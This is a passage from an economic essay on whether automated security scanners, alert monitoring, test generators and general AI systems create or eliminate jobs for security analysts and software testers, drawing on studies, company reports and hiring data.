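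This method depends on a flaw producing a recognizable sign, which errors in a program's logic often don't. Doupé and colleagues built a photo-selling website in which a customer could apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the price reached zero. Each request was valid and each page loaded normally, so recognizing the flaw requires knowing that customers are supposed to pay for the photos.

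They planted 16 vulnerabilities of various kinds in the site and ran 11 scanners against it, eight of them commercial. Each scanner ran in three modes. In the simplest, it received only the site's address. In the second, it also received a username and password. In the third, a person first clicked through the site to show the scanner where to look.

Together, the scanners found eight of the 16 vulnerabilities, and no single scanner found more than six. All of them missed the coupon flaw. A scanner found one of the eight only after a person had guided it through the site. A group of students with average security skills found 15 of the 16.

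Many of the scanners' failures were in reaching a flaw rather than recognizing it. No scanner could upload a photo without a person's help, so none could test the vulnerability in the upload form on its own. One scanner ran out of memory while following an online calendar in which every page linked to the next day.

False positives also added work. In the simplest mode, ten of the eleven scanners raised between 0 and 15 each, and the other raised 215. Doupé and colleagues concluded that users need a sophisticated understanding of both the website and the scanner, although vendors often sold scanners as "point-and-click" products.

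These results come from tests of 2010 tools on one purpose-built site, and they support the view less than they seem to. People already had to look for logic flaws before scanners existed, so scanners didn't create that work. The only new work is running the scanners and dismissing their false positives. The older work can keep people employed, but it can't explain why their number grew.

### Alerts and round-the-clock monitoring

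Network monitoring is the most promising case for the view, because watching for break-ins is the first duty the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for security analysts. Organizations install sensors that compare traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. A second system, usually called a SIEM, collects the sensors' alerts and other machines' records and combines related ones into alarms. A person then decides whether each alarm matters.

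That person may have to be available at any hour, since an alarm at three in the morning does little good if nobody reads it until nine. Many organizations therefore run a security operations center or pay another company to run one.

A security operations center that keeps one person on duty at all times needs about 4.4 employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works 2,000. It needs that many whether its tools raise ten alarms a night or a hundred, so a tool that halves the number of alarms saves no jobs there. But if the organization trusted a tool to act alone outside office hours, it would need only about one person for the role.

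Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, studied the daily work of staff at security operations centers. They surveyed 20 practitioners online, then interviewed 21 people at seven centers (five in Britain, one in Bulgaria and one in India). They reached most participants through senior managers they already had links with, so the sample isn't random.

In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Eighteen agreed that a human is needed to detect a possible attack and do the first analysis. The 99 percent in the title comes from one analyst, who was describing their own center and added, "We still have to look at them."

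Most of these supposed false positives were what one interviewee called "benign triggers", where the tool correctly matches its signature but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One signature looked for the words "drop tables", a command that deletes data from a database. A customer of the center sold a product with a similar name, apparently a kind of folding table, and every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't switch the signature off because a real attacker might use the same words.

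The distinction between false alarms and correct but unimportant ones helps explain a disagreement between studies. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 people at security operations centers and found that they did not regard false positives as a significant problem. Someone who doesn't count correct but unimportant alarms as false positives could say the same and still spend much of the day on them.

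The interviews are direct evidence that tools create work. Besides judging alarms, staff chose which data to collect and wrote and kept adjusting the rules for when an alarm goes off. At one center, analysts investigated a surge of unusual traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Staff at centers that serve paying customers also tended to forward doubtful alarms to be safe, which gave the customers more to check.

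But the number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of jobs. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analyzed 115 million network alerts recorded between 2018 and 2022 by the security center of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center had nine staff and received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Even if all nine had spent eight hours a day on nothing else, they would have had only between 2 and 11 seconds for each alert, so they cannot have examined most of them individually. If alerts doubled, such a center might ignore more of them rather than hire more staff.

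Only 0.01 percent of the alerts were connected with a successful attack, but investigating an attack afterward, mostly by hand, took 53 days on average. Nearly two-thirds of successful attacks required more than one analyst. Four of the 11 attacks during the period set off no network alert that could have revealed them, so some of the center's most demanding work did not begin with an alert from this tool.

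A major theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013 shows why companies keep people in the process, and why they might want to remove them. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had installed a $1.6 million system for detecting malicious software a few months earlier. The system detected the intruders' software, and staff at a center in Bangalore passed the alarm to another in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Most centers avoid such automatic responses because a mistaken one could interrupt the business.

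### The jobs that followed the tools

Three jobs illustrate how tools can lead to new positions, although none has a clear starting date.

The *alert analyst* decides which alarms are real. By 2013, Target was dividing this work between two centers. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed people with titles such as "Monitoring Analyst" and "L3 Analyst" (a senior grade). One interviewee was a "SIEM Engineer", a job that could not have existed before SIEM systems.

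A *vulnerability manager* keeps the list of flaws that scanners find, assigns each one to a team, and follows up until someone fixes it or accepts the risk. By 2010, several industry standards already required companies to use web scanners, which supported demand for this work.

The *bug-bounty triager* checks reports from outside researchers, whom a company pays for each genuine flaw. This example is weaker because the job arose from this way of paying researchers, though better tools do let them send in more reports with less effort.

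Of the three jobs, alert analyst is the most likely to account for much of the growth in official employment figures. Many organizations are too small to need a separate person for either of the other two, and vulnerability managers may have other job titles.

### Whether the tools caused the growth

Sceptics reply that tools and jobs may have grown together because something else increased both. The amount of software has grown, attacks may have increased, and regulators and industry bodies have imposed more rules. Any of these could lead an organization to both buy tools and hire analysts.

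A simple formula separates these influences:

Hours of work = amount of software × security events per unit of software × share of events noticed × hours per event noticed

The first two factors would have grown even without better tools. Tools mainly affect the last two, raising the share of events that people notice and reducing the time each one takes.

Suppose the amount of software doubles and each unit of it has 1.5 times as many security events. Better tools double the share of events that people notice and cut the time spent on each one by two-thirds. Total hours then double, because 2 × 1.5 × 2 × ⅓ = 2. Without the tools, hours would have tripled. But an observer who saw better tools, many more alarms and twice as much work might well conclude that the tools had caused the increase. In this example, the tools add work only if they cut the time per event by less than half.

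Even this formula may overstate how much work tools add, because it ignores the work they prevent. Google reported in 2017 that OSS-Fuzz often caught a bug within hours of a developer introducing it. The developer has to fix the bug, but that work comes from the new code rather than the fuzzer. Without the fuzzer, somebody might have had to deal with the bug years later, after an attack.

The case for regulation as a common cause of more tools and more jobs is clearest in web scanning. Doupé and colleagues name the payment-card industry's security standard as the most notable of those that required scanners. Bau's presentation *State of the Art* also lists web scanners as an accepted way to comply with card-industry rules. If a shop bought a scanner and hired someone to run it for this reason, tools and jobs would rise together, but the standard would have caused both. The standard is an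 industry rule rather than a law, but it has the same effect on a shop that wants to take cards.

The share of the work that comes from attackers is harder to estimate. In the Illinois data, at least 27 percent of alerts came from failed attacks and 49 percent were benign triggers. The benign triggers would not have needed anyone's attention without the monitoring tools, so the claim that tools create work holds for them. But these percentages are shares of alerts, and an investigation lasting weeks takes far more labor than thousands of alerts that nobody reads.

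Successful attacks at that center had also become rarer. Its records list 227 between 2002 and early 2022, but only 11 in roughly the last four years of that period. The rate fell from about 13 a year to fewer than three, although the center's defenses or its way of recording attacks may have changed. A rise in successful attacks therefore can't explain any growth in the center's work, but a rise in failed attacks might.

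Growth in software is unlikely to be the whole explanation either, since testers also had more software to check, yet their number fell in 2025.

The interviews also contain a small piece of evidence against the view. One public-sector center had no SIEM because its organization was slow to adopt new technology. Its analysts had to search each system's records separately, which slowed detection and triage. Lacking the tool therefore seems to have increased the work per alarm. But it may also have caused the center to notice fewer attacks, and the interviews do not show which effect was larger.

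Settling the question would require comparing changes in staff hours at organizations that adopted a tool with changes at similar organizations that did not. The Illinois center adopted such a tool in 2020, a router that automatically blocks some suspicious addresses. Yang and colleagues' data identify the alerts the router handled. But the data consist only of alerts and incident reports, so they don't show whether the nine staff spent the time saved on other security work or whether the center could have managed with eight.

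## The view that better tools absorb the tester's job

The number of software testers in the United States fell in 2025 even though there was more software to test. One explanation is that tools let the rest of a software team do the testing, so testing grows while the separate occupation of tester shrinks.

On this view, testers can lose their jobs even if no machine outperforms a good tester. Once tests are programs, developers can write them, and developers already know the code. Developers who test their own work also avoid handing it over, waiting, and returning to something they wrote a week ago. A company can therefore gain from merging the two jobs even while it wants more testing than before. In the opening section's arithmetic, the price elasticity of demand for testing could be well above 1, and testers would still lose jobs if the extra hours went to developers.

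### Automated regression testing

A regression is a fault that appears when a change breaks something that used to work. To catch regressions, a team reruns a collection of tests, called a test suite, after every change. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and contains an assertion, a line stating the expected result. If the result differs, the test fails and somebody investigates.

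A tester who spent two minutes on each of 500 checks would need almost 17 hours to run them all once by hand, so a team might do it only before a major release. A server can run the same checks in minutes after every change. Automation therefore greatly increases the amount of testing and removes nearly all the hours people spent repeating the checks.

People still have to write the tests and look into the failures. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes writing good regression tests as one of the most expensive activities in software maintenance. Researchers have been trying to automate test writing too.

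### Three ways to generate tests

Suppose the clinics' software has a function that decides whether a patient needs a parent's signature. The clinics' rule is that patients under 18 need one. The developer wrote "age ≤ 18" instead of "age < 18", so the program wrongly requires a parent's signature for 18-year-olds.

Randoop, a tool for Java programs, generates random call sequences. It calls a function with arbitrary values, keeps the result, and passes it to another function. If a sequence runs without an error, Randoop can extend it into a longer one. This takes little computation, but it rarely produces a particular value, such as an age of exactly 18 or the four-byte marker in the fuzzing example.

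KLEE, a tool for C programs, uses *symbolic execution*. If a program checks whether an age is over 18, KLEE runs it with an unknown in place of the age. At the comparison, it splits the run into two paths, one for ages up to 18 and one for higher ages, and asks a mathematical solver for an example of each, which might be 0 and 19. This method is good at conditions that random values almost never satisfy, because the solver works out the required value directly. Its weakness is the number of paths, which reaches about a million in a program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions.

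EvoSuite uses *evolutionary search*. It tries to cover every branch, meaning every possible outcome of each decision in the code. With the signature function, the search could go like this:

1. EvoSuite creates some random test suites. One of them uses the ages 1,204 and 95. The function answers "no signature needed" for both, so the "yes" branch has not run.
2. It scores the suites by how close they come to the missing branch. An age of 95 misses by 77, and an age of 1,204 misses by 1,186.
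3. It combines and randomly alters the better suites. The 95 becomes 60 in one copy and later 18 in another.
4. At 18 the "yes" branch runs. The suite now covers both branches, and the search stops.
5. EvoSuite removes tests that add no coverage, leaving one for 95 and one for 18.
6. It runs the two tests and turns the results into assertions: "no" for 95 and "yes" for 18.

If the search had jumped from 60 to 7, the suite would also have had full branch coverage, but it would have missed the faulty boundary. Coverage measures which code ran, so a suite can have full coverage without including the one input that reveals the fault.

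### The test oracle problem

In the example, the search did find the input that reveals the fault, an age of 18, but the suite records the program's wrong answer as the correct one. EvoSuite has only the program to work from, and the clinics' rule isn't stated there.

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong. A crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is for, so fuzzing can run for months without anyone stating what the correct output would be. Fraser and Arcuri's *1600 Faults in 100 Projects* lists other rules that a machine can check, such as conditions the developers wrote into the code and the requirement that a function raise only errors it has declared. The signature function never crashes and breaks none of these rules, so only someone who knows the clinics' policy can tell that its answer for 18 is wrong.

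EvoSuite's method of choosing assertions can even favor ones that fail on the correct program. The tool makes small changes to the code, called mutants, and prefers assertions that fail on many of them. One obvious mutant replaces "≤" with "<", which produces the program the clinics wanted. The assertion that an 18-year-old needs a signature fails on this mutant, so the tool counts the incorrect assertion as useful.

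If a generated test has recorded a function's faulty behavior, it fails when a developer later corrects the function, and the correction looks like a regression. Someone must then work out whether the code or the test is wrong. Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues note in *How Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Influence Software Maintenance?* that people generally find generated tests harder to read than handwritten ones.

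### Experiments on generated tests

For decades, researchers assumed that generated tests would save labor because checking a finished test should be quicker than writing one. Fraser, Staats and colleagues tested this assumption in two experiments, reported in *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (2015). They had already published the first in 2013.

The first experiment had 49 participants, five from industry and the rest from the University of Sheffield's computer science department. Each received a class, a self-contained unit of a Java program, along with documentation describing what it should do. The researchers had planted five faults in each class, and participants had an hour to write tests that revealed them. Some wrote their tests by hand, while others started with a test suite from EvoSuite and corrected it.

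EvoSuite greatly raised coverage. On one class, Option, median branch coverage was 86 percent with the tool and 21 percent by hand. But people using the tool did not find more faults on average on any of the three classes. They also finished with more wrong tests, meaning tests that failed on the correct version of the class. For Option, they averaged 8.5, compared with 1.2 for people working by hand.

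In the second experiment, 48 students each tested one class with EvoSuite and another by hand, which gave 12 results for each combination of class and method. The table shows the averages.

| Class | Faults found with EvoSuite | Faults found by hand | Branch coverage with EvoSuite | Branch coverage by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option | 0.33 | 0.58 | 82% | 19% |
| Rational | 1.92 | 1.17 | 83% | 82% |
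| DocType | 0.83 | 1.00 | 81% | 27% |
| ArrayIntList | 0.75 | 0.08 | 79% | 50% |

None of the differences in faults found is statistically significant. Averaged over the four classes, participants found 0.96 faults with the tool and 0.71 by hand, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. It does show that coverage can rise substantially without a comparable rise in faults found.

The oracle problem explains much of this. In the first experiment, EvoSuite's initial suites could have revealed an average of 2.6 to 3 of the five faults if participants had corrected every wrong assertion, but they rarely did. On the class called Rational, participants spent the first 20 to 30 minutes of the hour studying the generated tests, about three minutes per test, before they began testing in earnest. Those who added more tests of their own tended to find more faults, and those who left more generated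 tests unchanged tended to find fewer.

In *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015) evaluated test-generation tools without human testers. They ran Randoop, EvoSuite and Agitar on 357 real faults from open-source Java projects, generating ten test suites for each tool and fault. Together the tools detected 55.7 percent of the faults, but only 19.9 percent of the individual suites detected a fault. A company would therefore have to run several tools many times to approach the 55.7 percent detection rate.

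Even that figure overstates how well the tools find existing faults. The researchers generated the tests from the corrected programs and ran them on the faulty ones, so the outputs recorded in the tests were already correct. This is a reasonable approximation of regression testing, where the program used to work and a recent change may have broken it. But if a new function is faulty from the start, there is no correct version to generate the tests from.

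### Tests written by language models

A language model can read documentation and comments as well as code, so it might work out what a program is supposed to do, but its success depends heavily on what it is given. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reports that a model became worse at recognizing correct assertions when the accompanying code was buggy, because it tended to treat what the code did as what it was meant to do.

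Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often this leads to harmful tests. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three open-source projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), using faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote regression tests from the faulty code, and the researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version.

Between 8 and 17 percent of the tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one, so they would have counted a correct fix as an error. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions. Existing tools would have revealed fewer faults, because they discard any test that fails on the code being tested. The researchers kept such tests if they still failed after six attempts at revision.

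After several later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 percent of the harmful tests still protected their faults. The faults were artificial, and the researchers chose ones that existing tests had missed, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary bugs. The experiment also simulates a developer who accepts the tests without checking them, and checking is the step that a company would skip to save labor.

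Models write better test assertions when they can't copy the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gave five models written requirements, but not the program, for ten real bugs in a Java library. The models' assertions matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program's behavior. But the researchers had written those requirements by hand after comparing the buggy and corrected versions, so people had already determined the correct behavior.

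A similar difference may explain why one recent experiment with human testers had a better result than the EvoSuite experiments. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025) gave 30 master's students an hour to find faults in a Java library using tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The students had the documentation and a compiled version of the library, but not its source code. They found 6.5 faults on average, compared with 3.7 for an earlier group working by hand. False positives also rose, from 2.7 to 5.1 per person, roughly in proportion to the faults found.

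The two groups took part more than a decade apart, so the students may have differed in ways unrelated to language models. Participants could also withhold their results, so some of the weaker ones may be missing. If the gain is real, a team could find the same faults with considerably fewer hours of test writing, and each hour would produce more results to check.

### Test generation at Meta

Meta has tried two kinds of generated tests on its own software. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes one of them, a system that guards against future privacy bugs. One language-model agent writes a version of the program with a plausible privacy bug, and a second checks whether that version behaves differently from the original. A third writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the altered version.

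In late 2024 Meta ran the system on 10,795 classes, and it produced 571 tests. In trials on Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36 percent relevant to privacy. Nearly half of the 571 tests covered no new lines of code, so a tool that selected tests only for coverage would have discarded them. Like EvoSuite, the system treats the current program as correct.

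The newer system looks for bugs in changes that developers have just submitted. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model what a change was meant to do and how it might go wrong. The model then wrote tests for those risks, and the system kept any test that passed on the old code and failed on the new. This produced a warning for 7.9 percent of the changes tested, compared with 4.0 percent from simply assuming that each change was buggy.

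A warning of this kind means only that behavior has changed, which may be what the developer wanted. Automated judges filtered the warnings and cut human review by about 70 percent. The researchers then sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether the new behavior was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures.

These engineers acted as the test oracle, which took little of their time. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes. At five minutes each, the 33 messages that led to no confirmed bug would have taken less than three hours. The researchers spent far more time developing the system and examining 600 changes by hand, but that was engineering and research rather than routine testing. The system thus left a small but important part of the tester's work to developers.

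### Microsoft's reorganization

Companies were moving testing to developers long before language models could write tests. According to slides from Microsoft's Engineering Excellence group, the company's developers originally did everything, and large projects later made testing a formal role. Many of its testers were software development engineers in test (SDETs), who wrote programs to test other programs. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)* reports that a ratio of two developers to one SDET was common across the company until about 2014.

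In July 2014 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's new chief executive, told Bloomberg that for cloud software, having developers test and fix bugs made more sense than having a separate team do it, according to a report reposted by Scrum Inc. A week after he promised leaner processes in a memo to staff, Microsoft said it would cut 18,000 jobs, which eWeek's *Microsoft Lays Off 2,100, Closes Research Lab* (2014) puts at 14 percent of its workforce.

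Most of those cuts had little to do with testing. Fortune (2014) attributes about 12,500 of them to the phone business Microsoft bought from Nokia, leaving about 5,500 for everything else, including marketing. Dice (2014), citing Business Insider, reports that test engineers were among the hardest hit, particularly in the Windows unit. Commenters on a blog popular with employees gave similar accounts, but The Seattle Times noted that the company had not specified where the cuts fell, so the number of testers who lost their jobs is uncertain.

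Other testers changed roles. BestHub describes a Microsoft policy of "combined engineering", which merged the developer and tester jobs, so developers learned to test and testers learned to write product code. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes an older account in which many SDETs had become developers by choice before the merger.

Supporters of the change say that quality improved. Leadership in Tech's *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance* (2023) lists better code, faster fixes and more satisfied engineers among the benefits. DevX quotes an Ars Technica article that says the team behind Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool, built better software and released it more often. A blog post, *Disappointing article on Ars Technica* (2014), objected that the article relied on anecdotes and avoided hard data. The objection is fair. Counts of the bugs that reached customers before and after the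 change would be much better evidence, but they would need careful interpretation because Microsoft was also changing how often it released software.

The case is stronger evidence that a company can do without testing as a separate job than that tools alone make this possible. Nadella explained the merger as a better way to build cloud software. Automated regression tests probably made the merger easier, since a developer could run thousands of checks without a tester's help, but SDETs had been writing such tests for years without losing their jobs.

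### Why tester employment fell in 2025

The official counts show the recent fall but not its cause. Plausible explanations are AI, offshoring, a downturn in technology hiring, and the reclassification of testers as developers.

A downturn would explain the fall better if the number of developers had also fallen, but it grew by more than 1 percent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the two occupations work in almost the same mix of industries. Computer systems design employs 30 percent of testers and 29 percent of developers, and finance employs 13 percent of testers and 11 percent of developers. A slump in those industries should therefore have affected both groups. Employers short of money might still cut testers first, because they can ship a product without them for a while. A downturn could then explain when the jobs were lost, but something else would have to explain why employers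 considered testers more expendable.

Offshoring as an explanation has the same difficulty, since companies can also send development abroad. It fits the evidence only if testing is easier to move than development. That may be true of tests with written steps, which a distant contractor can follow more easily than a half-finished design. If so, tester jobs should have grown in the countries that received the work, but US figures don't cover those jobs.

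The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, because developers had language models that could write tests by 2024. But Meta's specialized systems were still at an early stage, and a few hundred generated tests can't account for 14,000 jobs. General coding assistants are a more likely cause. If they let developers write tests as quickly as Ramler and colleagues' students did, employers could have left tester vacancies unfilled without installing a test generator.

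Reclassifying testers as developers would most directly produce the pattern of fewer testers and more developers, and Microsoft had shown how the two roles might be merged. One objection is that developers' median pay was $135,980 in 2025, about 30 percent above testers', so a company that changed titles might also have had to raise pay.

These explanations overlap. A company might give developers an AI assistant, ask them to write their own tests, and retitle half its testers when money is tight. On present evidence, a merger of roles is the most likely single explanation, and a general downturn is the least likely to explain the fall on its own. Payroll records that track individual testers could help test this by showing how many stayed with the same employer under a new title. The fall also covers only one year, which is limited evidence of a lasting trend.

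### The reply that the work moved

Defenders of the optimistic view reply that testing has moved to other people rather than disappeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists testing among developers' duties, and the combined number of developers and testers still rose in 2025.

The reply is partly right, as a hypothetical team shows. The team has 20 developers and 10 testers, a ratio once common at Microsoft. The company merges the two jobs and keeps 26 engineers, who each spend a fifth of their time on testing. In official figures, the team would have 10 fewer testers and 6 more developers. Testing labor would have fallen from 10 full-time jobs to about 5, and total employment by 4. Counting only testers would overstate both losses, but both would have occurred even though all the testing still got done.

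The same thing could happen in AI safety if the engineers who build the models took over the safety testing.

One argument for keeping separate testers is that they read the requirements independently. If the developer who wrote "age ≤ 18" misunderstood the clinics' rule, the same developer will probably write a test that expects 18-year-olds to need a signature, and would tell a system like Meta's that the behavior was intended. A tester who reads the rule afresh is more likely to notice the mistake. But this protection requires people to check what the tests expect, which may take far fewer testers than writing and running all the tests once did.

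## The view that general AI systems break the pattern

Fuzzers and test generators each took over one stage of the work and left the next stage to people. A general AI system can attempt every stage, because most of the work consists of reading and writing code. People who hold this view can accept that automation creates new work, as it did in security, but they deny that the new work will go to people.

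### How long people keep a new task

Acemoglu and Restrepo's simplest model helps to make the claim exact. Labor's share of income there is N − I, where N rises as new tasks appear and I rises as machines take over old ones. As an illustration that goes beyond their paper, suppose N rises by g a year and machines master each task T years after it appears. Then I today equals the value N had T years ago, and

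N − I = g × T

If N rises by 0.05 a year and machines take 12 years to become able to do each new task, labor's share is 0.6. If they take 2 years, the share is 0.1, and new tasks would have to appear six times as fast to bring it back to 0.6. So the reinstatement effect can fade even while automation creates as many new tasks as before.

Fuzzing gives a rough idea of T. People had been writing harnesses for OSS-Fuzz for about seven years when Google showed that language models could write them too. Reviewing machine-written patches is a much newer task, and Google already regards its engineers' part in it as temporary. Two cases from one company can't establish a trend, but they illustrate what people who hold this view expect to happen generally.

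### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

One of the model's two authors has since taken the argument to its limit. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or "compute", into every kind of useful work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend him for defining AGI in economic terms. In his model, people and computers can both supply any kind of work:

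Work done = human labor + compute used ÷ α

Here α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. It is infinite for anything computers cannot do.

The argument depends on two premises, that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo's list of tasks covers all valuable work, so it already includes any job that a future security tool might create. Under the first premise, machines will eventually be able to do those jobs too, so new tasks don't protect labor in this model. The paper works out what would follow if AI could do everything, but offers no evidence that it will. Somebody who expects people to keep an advantage in some security tasks can accept the mathematics and reject the first premise.

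Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or maintaining national security, must expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. *Supplementary* work, such as hospitality or crafts, can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows. He proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

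If only people did some bottleneck task, their limited hours would hold back an economy whose compute kept growing, so it would be worth moving some compute to that task. Restrepo argues that this holds even if people are relatively better at the task. Countries that trade tend to specialize in what they do relatively best, but he replies that when one becomes far larger than the other, the larger one produces both goods.

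Computer security is probably bottleneck work, since an economy that runs on more and more computers needs more protection for them. Restrepo also lists reducing existential risks as an example of work that compute may be used for. If that work includes AI safety, machines would do most of it in his model.

The model predicts more about pay than about jobs. If $30 of compute can replicate an hour of the hardest work an analyst can do, no employer will pay the analyst more than $30 an hour. Total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, but labor's share of income falls toward zero. The model doesn't predict unemployment because it assumes competitive markets in which people can always find some use for their skills, so an occupation could keep all its members even after it stops being important.

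The path to that point depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and pay changes gradually too. If compute is plentiful and the obstacle is better algorithms, each advance automates a task immediately. Workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do may then earn a large premium, which disappears when the last of those tasks is automated. Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

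### From finding to patching in one contest

In 2025, a public contest tested whether a single system can cover several stages of security work. The contest was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, held over two years. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems to find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects.

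The final took place in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code containing 63 flaws planted for the contest. Together they found 54 of the flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws, and the teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task.

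These figures come from the organizer, but the flaws were planted, so the teams' finds could be checked against a known list. The totals combine seven systems and so overstate what any single one achieved. The $152 is a cost per task, not per flaw, and DARPA doesn't say that it includes the two years of development. DARPA compares it with the bounties that companies pay for reported bugs, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But companies pay bounties for flaws their own staff missed, which may be much harder to find than flaws planted for a contest.

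The contest is most informative about the second half of the work. The systems patched 80 percent of the planted flaws they found. In the opening section's worked example, suppose a system finds every flaw unaided and fixes 80 percent of them. A person spends the usual 40 hours triaging and fixing each of the rest, and 4 hours checking each machine-written patch. The human hours per flaw are then

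0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2

Once a system can write patches, employment depends heavily on how long people spend checking them. If checking a patch takes 4 hours, the group of 50 keeps its jobs only if the number of flaws rises about ninefold, compared with 2.2 times when the tool only sped up finding flaws. If checking takes 20 hours, the total is 24 hours per flaw, and a fourfold rise is enough.

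The contest also gives some evidence about whether the systems were general. The top two teams combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Theori, which came third, relied mainly on models and claimed that its system would still function without its other components. It also spent the least per patched flaw. General models could evidently do most of the work of finding and patching flaws by themselves in mid-2025, though the two best results came from teams that also used specialized tools. The models Theori used, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, are well behind those of 2026.

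After the final, DARPA offered the finalists up to $1.4 million in bonuses for using their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the end of this work in March 2026. DARPA tracked how the teams engaged with each project's maintainers, a kind of human cooperation that the contest had not tested.

### Researchers who expect to lose their own specialty

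Some of the strongest support for this view comes from people whose own work is at stake. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that AI agents will replace most human vulnerability research. The essay appeared on March 30, 2026, at least a week before Anthropic announced Mythos.

Ptacek thinks the work suits machines unusually well. Most of it consists of matching code against known types of flaw and working out whether an attacker could reach them. An attack either works or it doesn't, so each trial has a clear result and provides the test oracle that software testers often lack. He estimates that researchers spent 20 percent of their time on computer science and 80 percent on slow puzzle-solving, and he expects machines to take over the puzzle-solving. In his own career, the most important findings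 were usually boring.

His main example is Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 produced 500 validated, high-severity vulnerabilities. An Anthropic researcher told him that the model also checked its own reports in a separate step, and that nearly all of them held up. If so, the model had taken over part of the triage as well as the search for vulnerabilities. But this is the developer's account of its own product, relayed in conversation. An independent count of how many reports the maintainers confirmed would be better evidence.

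Ptacek asked veteran researchers about his forecast. None disagreed with its direction, though some doubted that the change would go as far as he predicted. One expected layered defenses to keep attacks difficult even when flaws are easy to find, and thought people who can use specialized analysis tools would do best. Another argued that the models recombine published techniques, and that many techniques have never been published. Ptacek accepts that this leaves a role for the very best researchers. He asked acquaintances, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks.

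Replies to the essay were mixed. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, thinks Ptacek is right but left out another major development. The newsletter thereformedanalyst calls the argument incomplete, citing AI's present limits and the habits of security practitioners. PentesterLab (2026) gives some support to the point about unpublished techniques. It describes how the researcher James Kettle split his process into stages and worked out which ones suited AI, ordinary code or a person. Kettle observed that giving a model more context can make it less creative, because it keeps returning to known techniques.

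Even if Ptacek is entirely right, his forecast supports only part of the general-AI view, because it mainly concerns finding flaws and building attacks. If machines took over finding flaws but left people to handle the reports, the old pattern would continue, only faster. The general-AI view also requires machines to take over triage, patching and release, and the contest is better evidence for that than the essay. Ptacek wonders whether open-source developers could keep up with a steady flow of genuine reports, which assumes that people will still be handling them.

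### Hiring in early 2026

In early 2026, employers did not seem to expect to need fewer security staff. The Indian Express reported in May that cybersecurity postings on the job site Glassdoor were 11 percent higher in the first quarter than a year earlier. Austin Cowan, who recruits security executives for Heidrick & Struggles, said that roles he used to see once a year were now arriving every week. Another recruiter, Michael Piacente of Hitch Partners, said requests had increased five- to sevenfold since the previous autumn. Pay packages of $7 million or $8 million had become more common for the most senior people.

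This evidence is limited. Executive recruiters see only a tiny part of the market, and they benefit from appearing busy. The Glassdoor figure covers more jobs but ends in March, and Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so the announcement did not cause the first-quarter rise in postings.

SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), a larger survey with 947 respondents, supports the same conclusion. SANS (2026), an institute that trains security staff, presented the results in March. When respondents were asked about the main effects of AI on their teams, 49 percent named less time on manual analysis and 48 percent named automated workflows. Only 16 percent named a smaller headcount, according to the text, though the accompanying chart shows 18 percent. Among organizations adding roles, 34 percent had filled an AI security specialist position.

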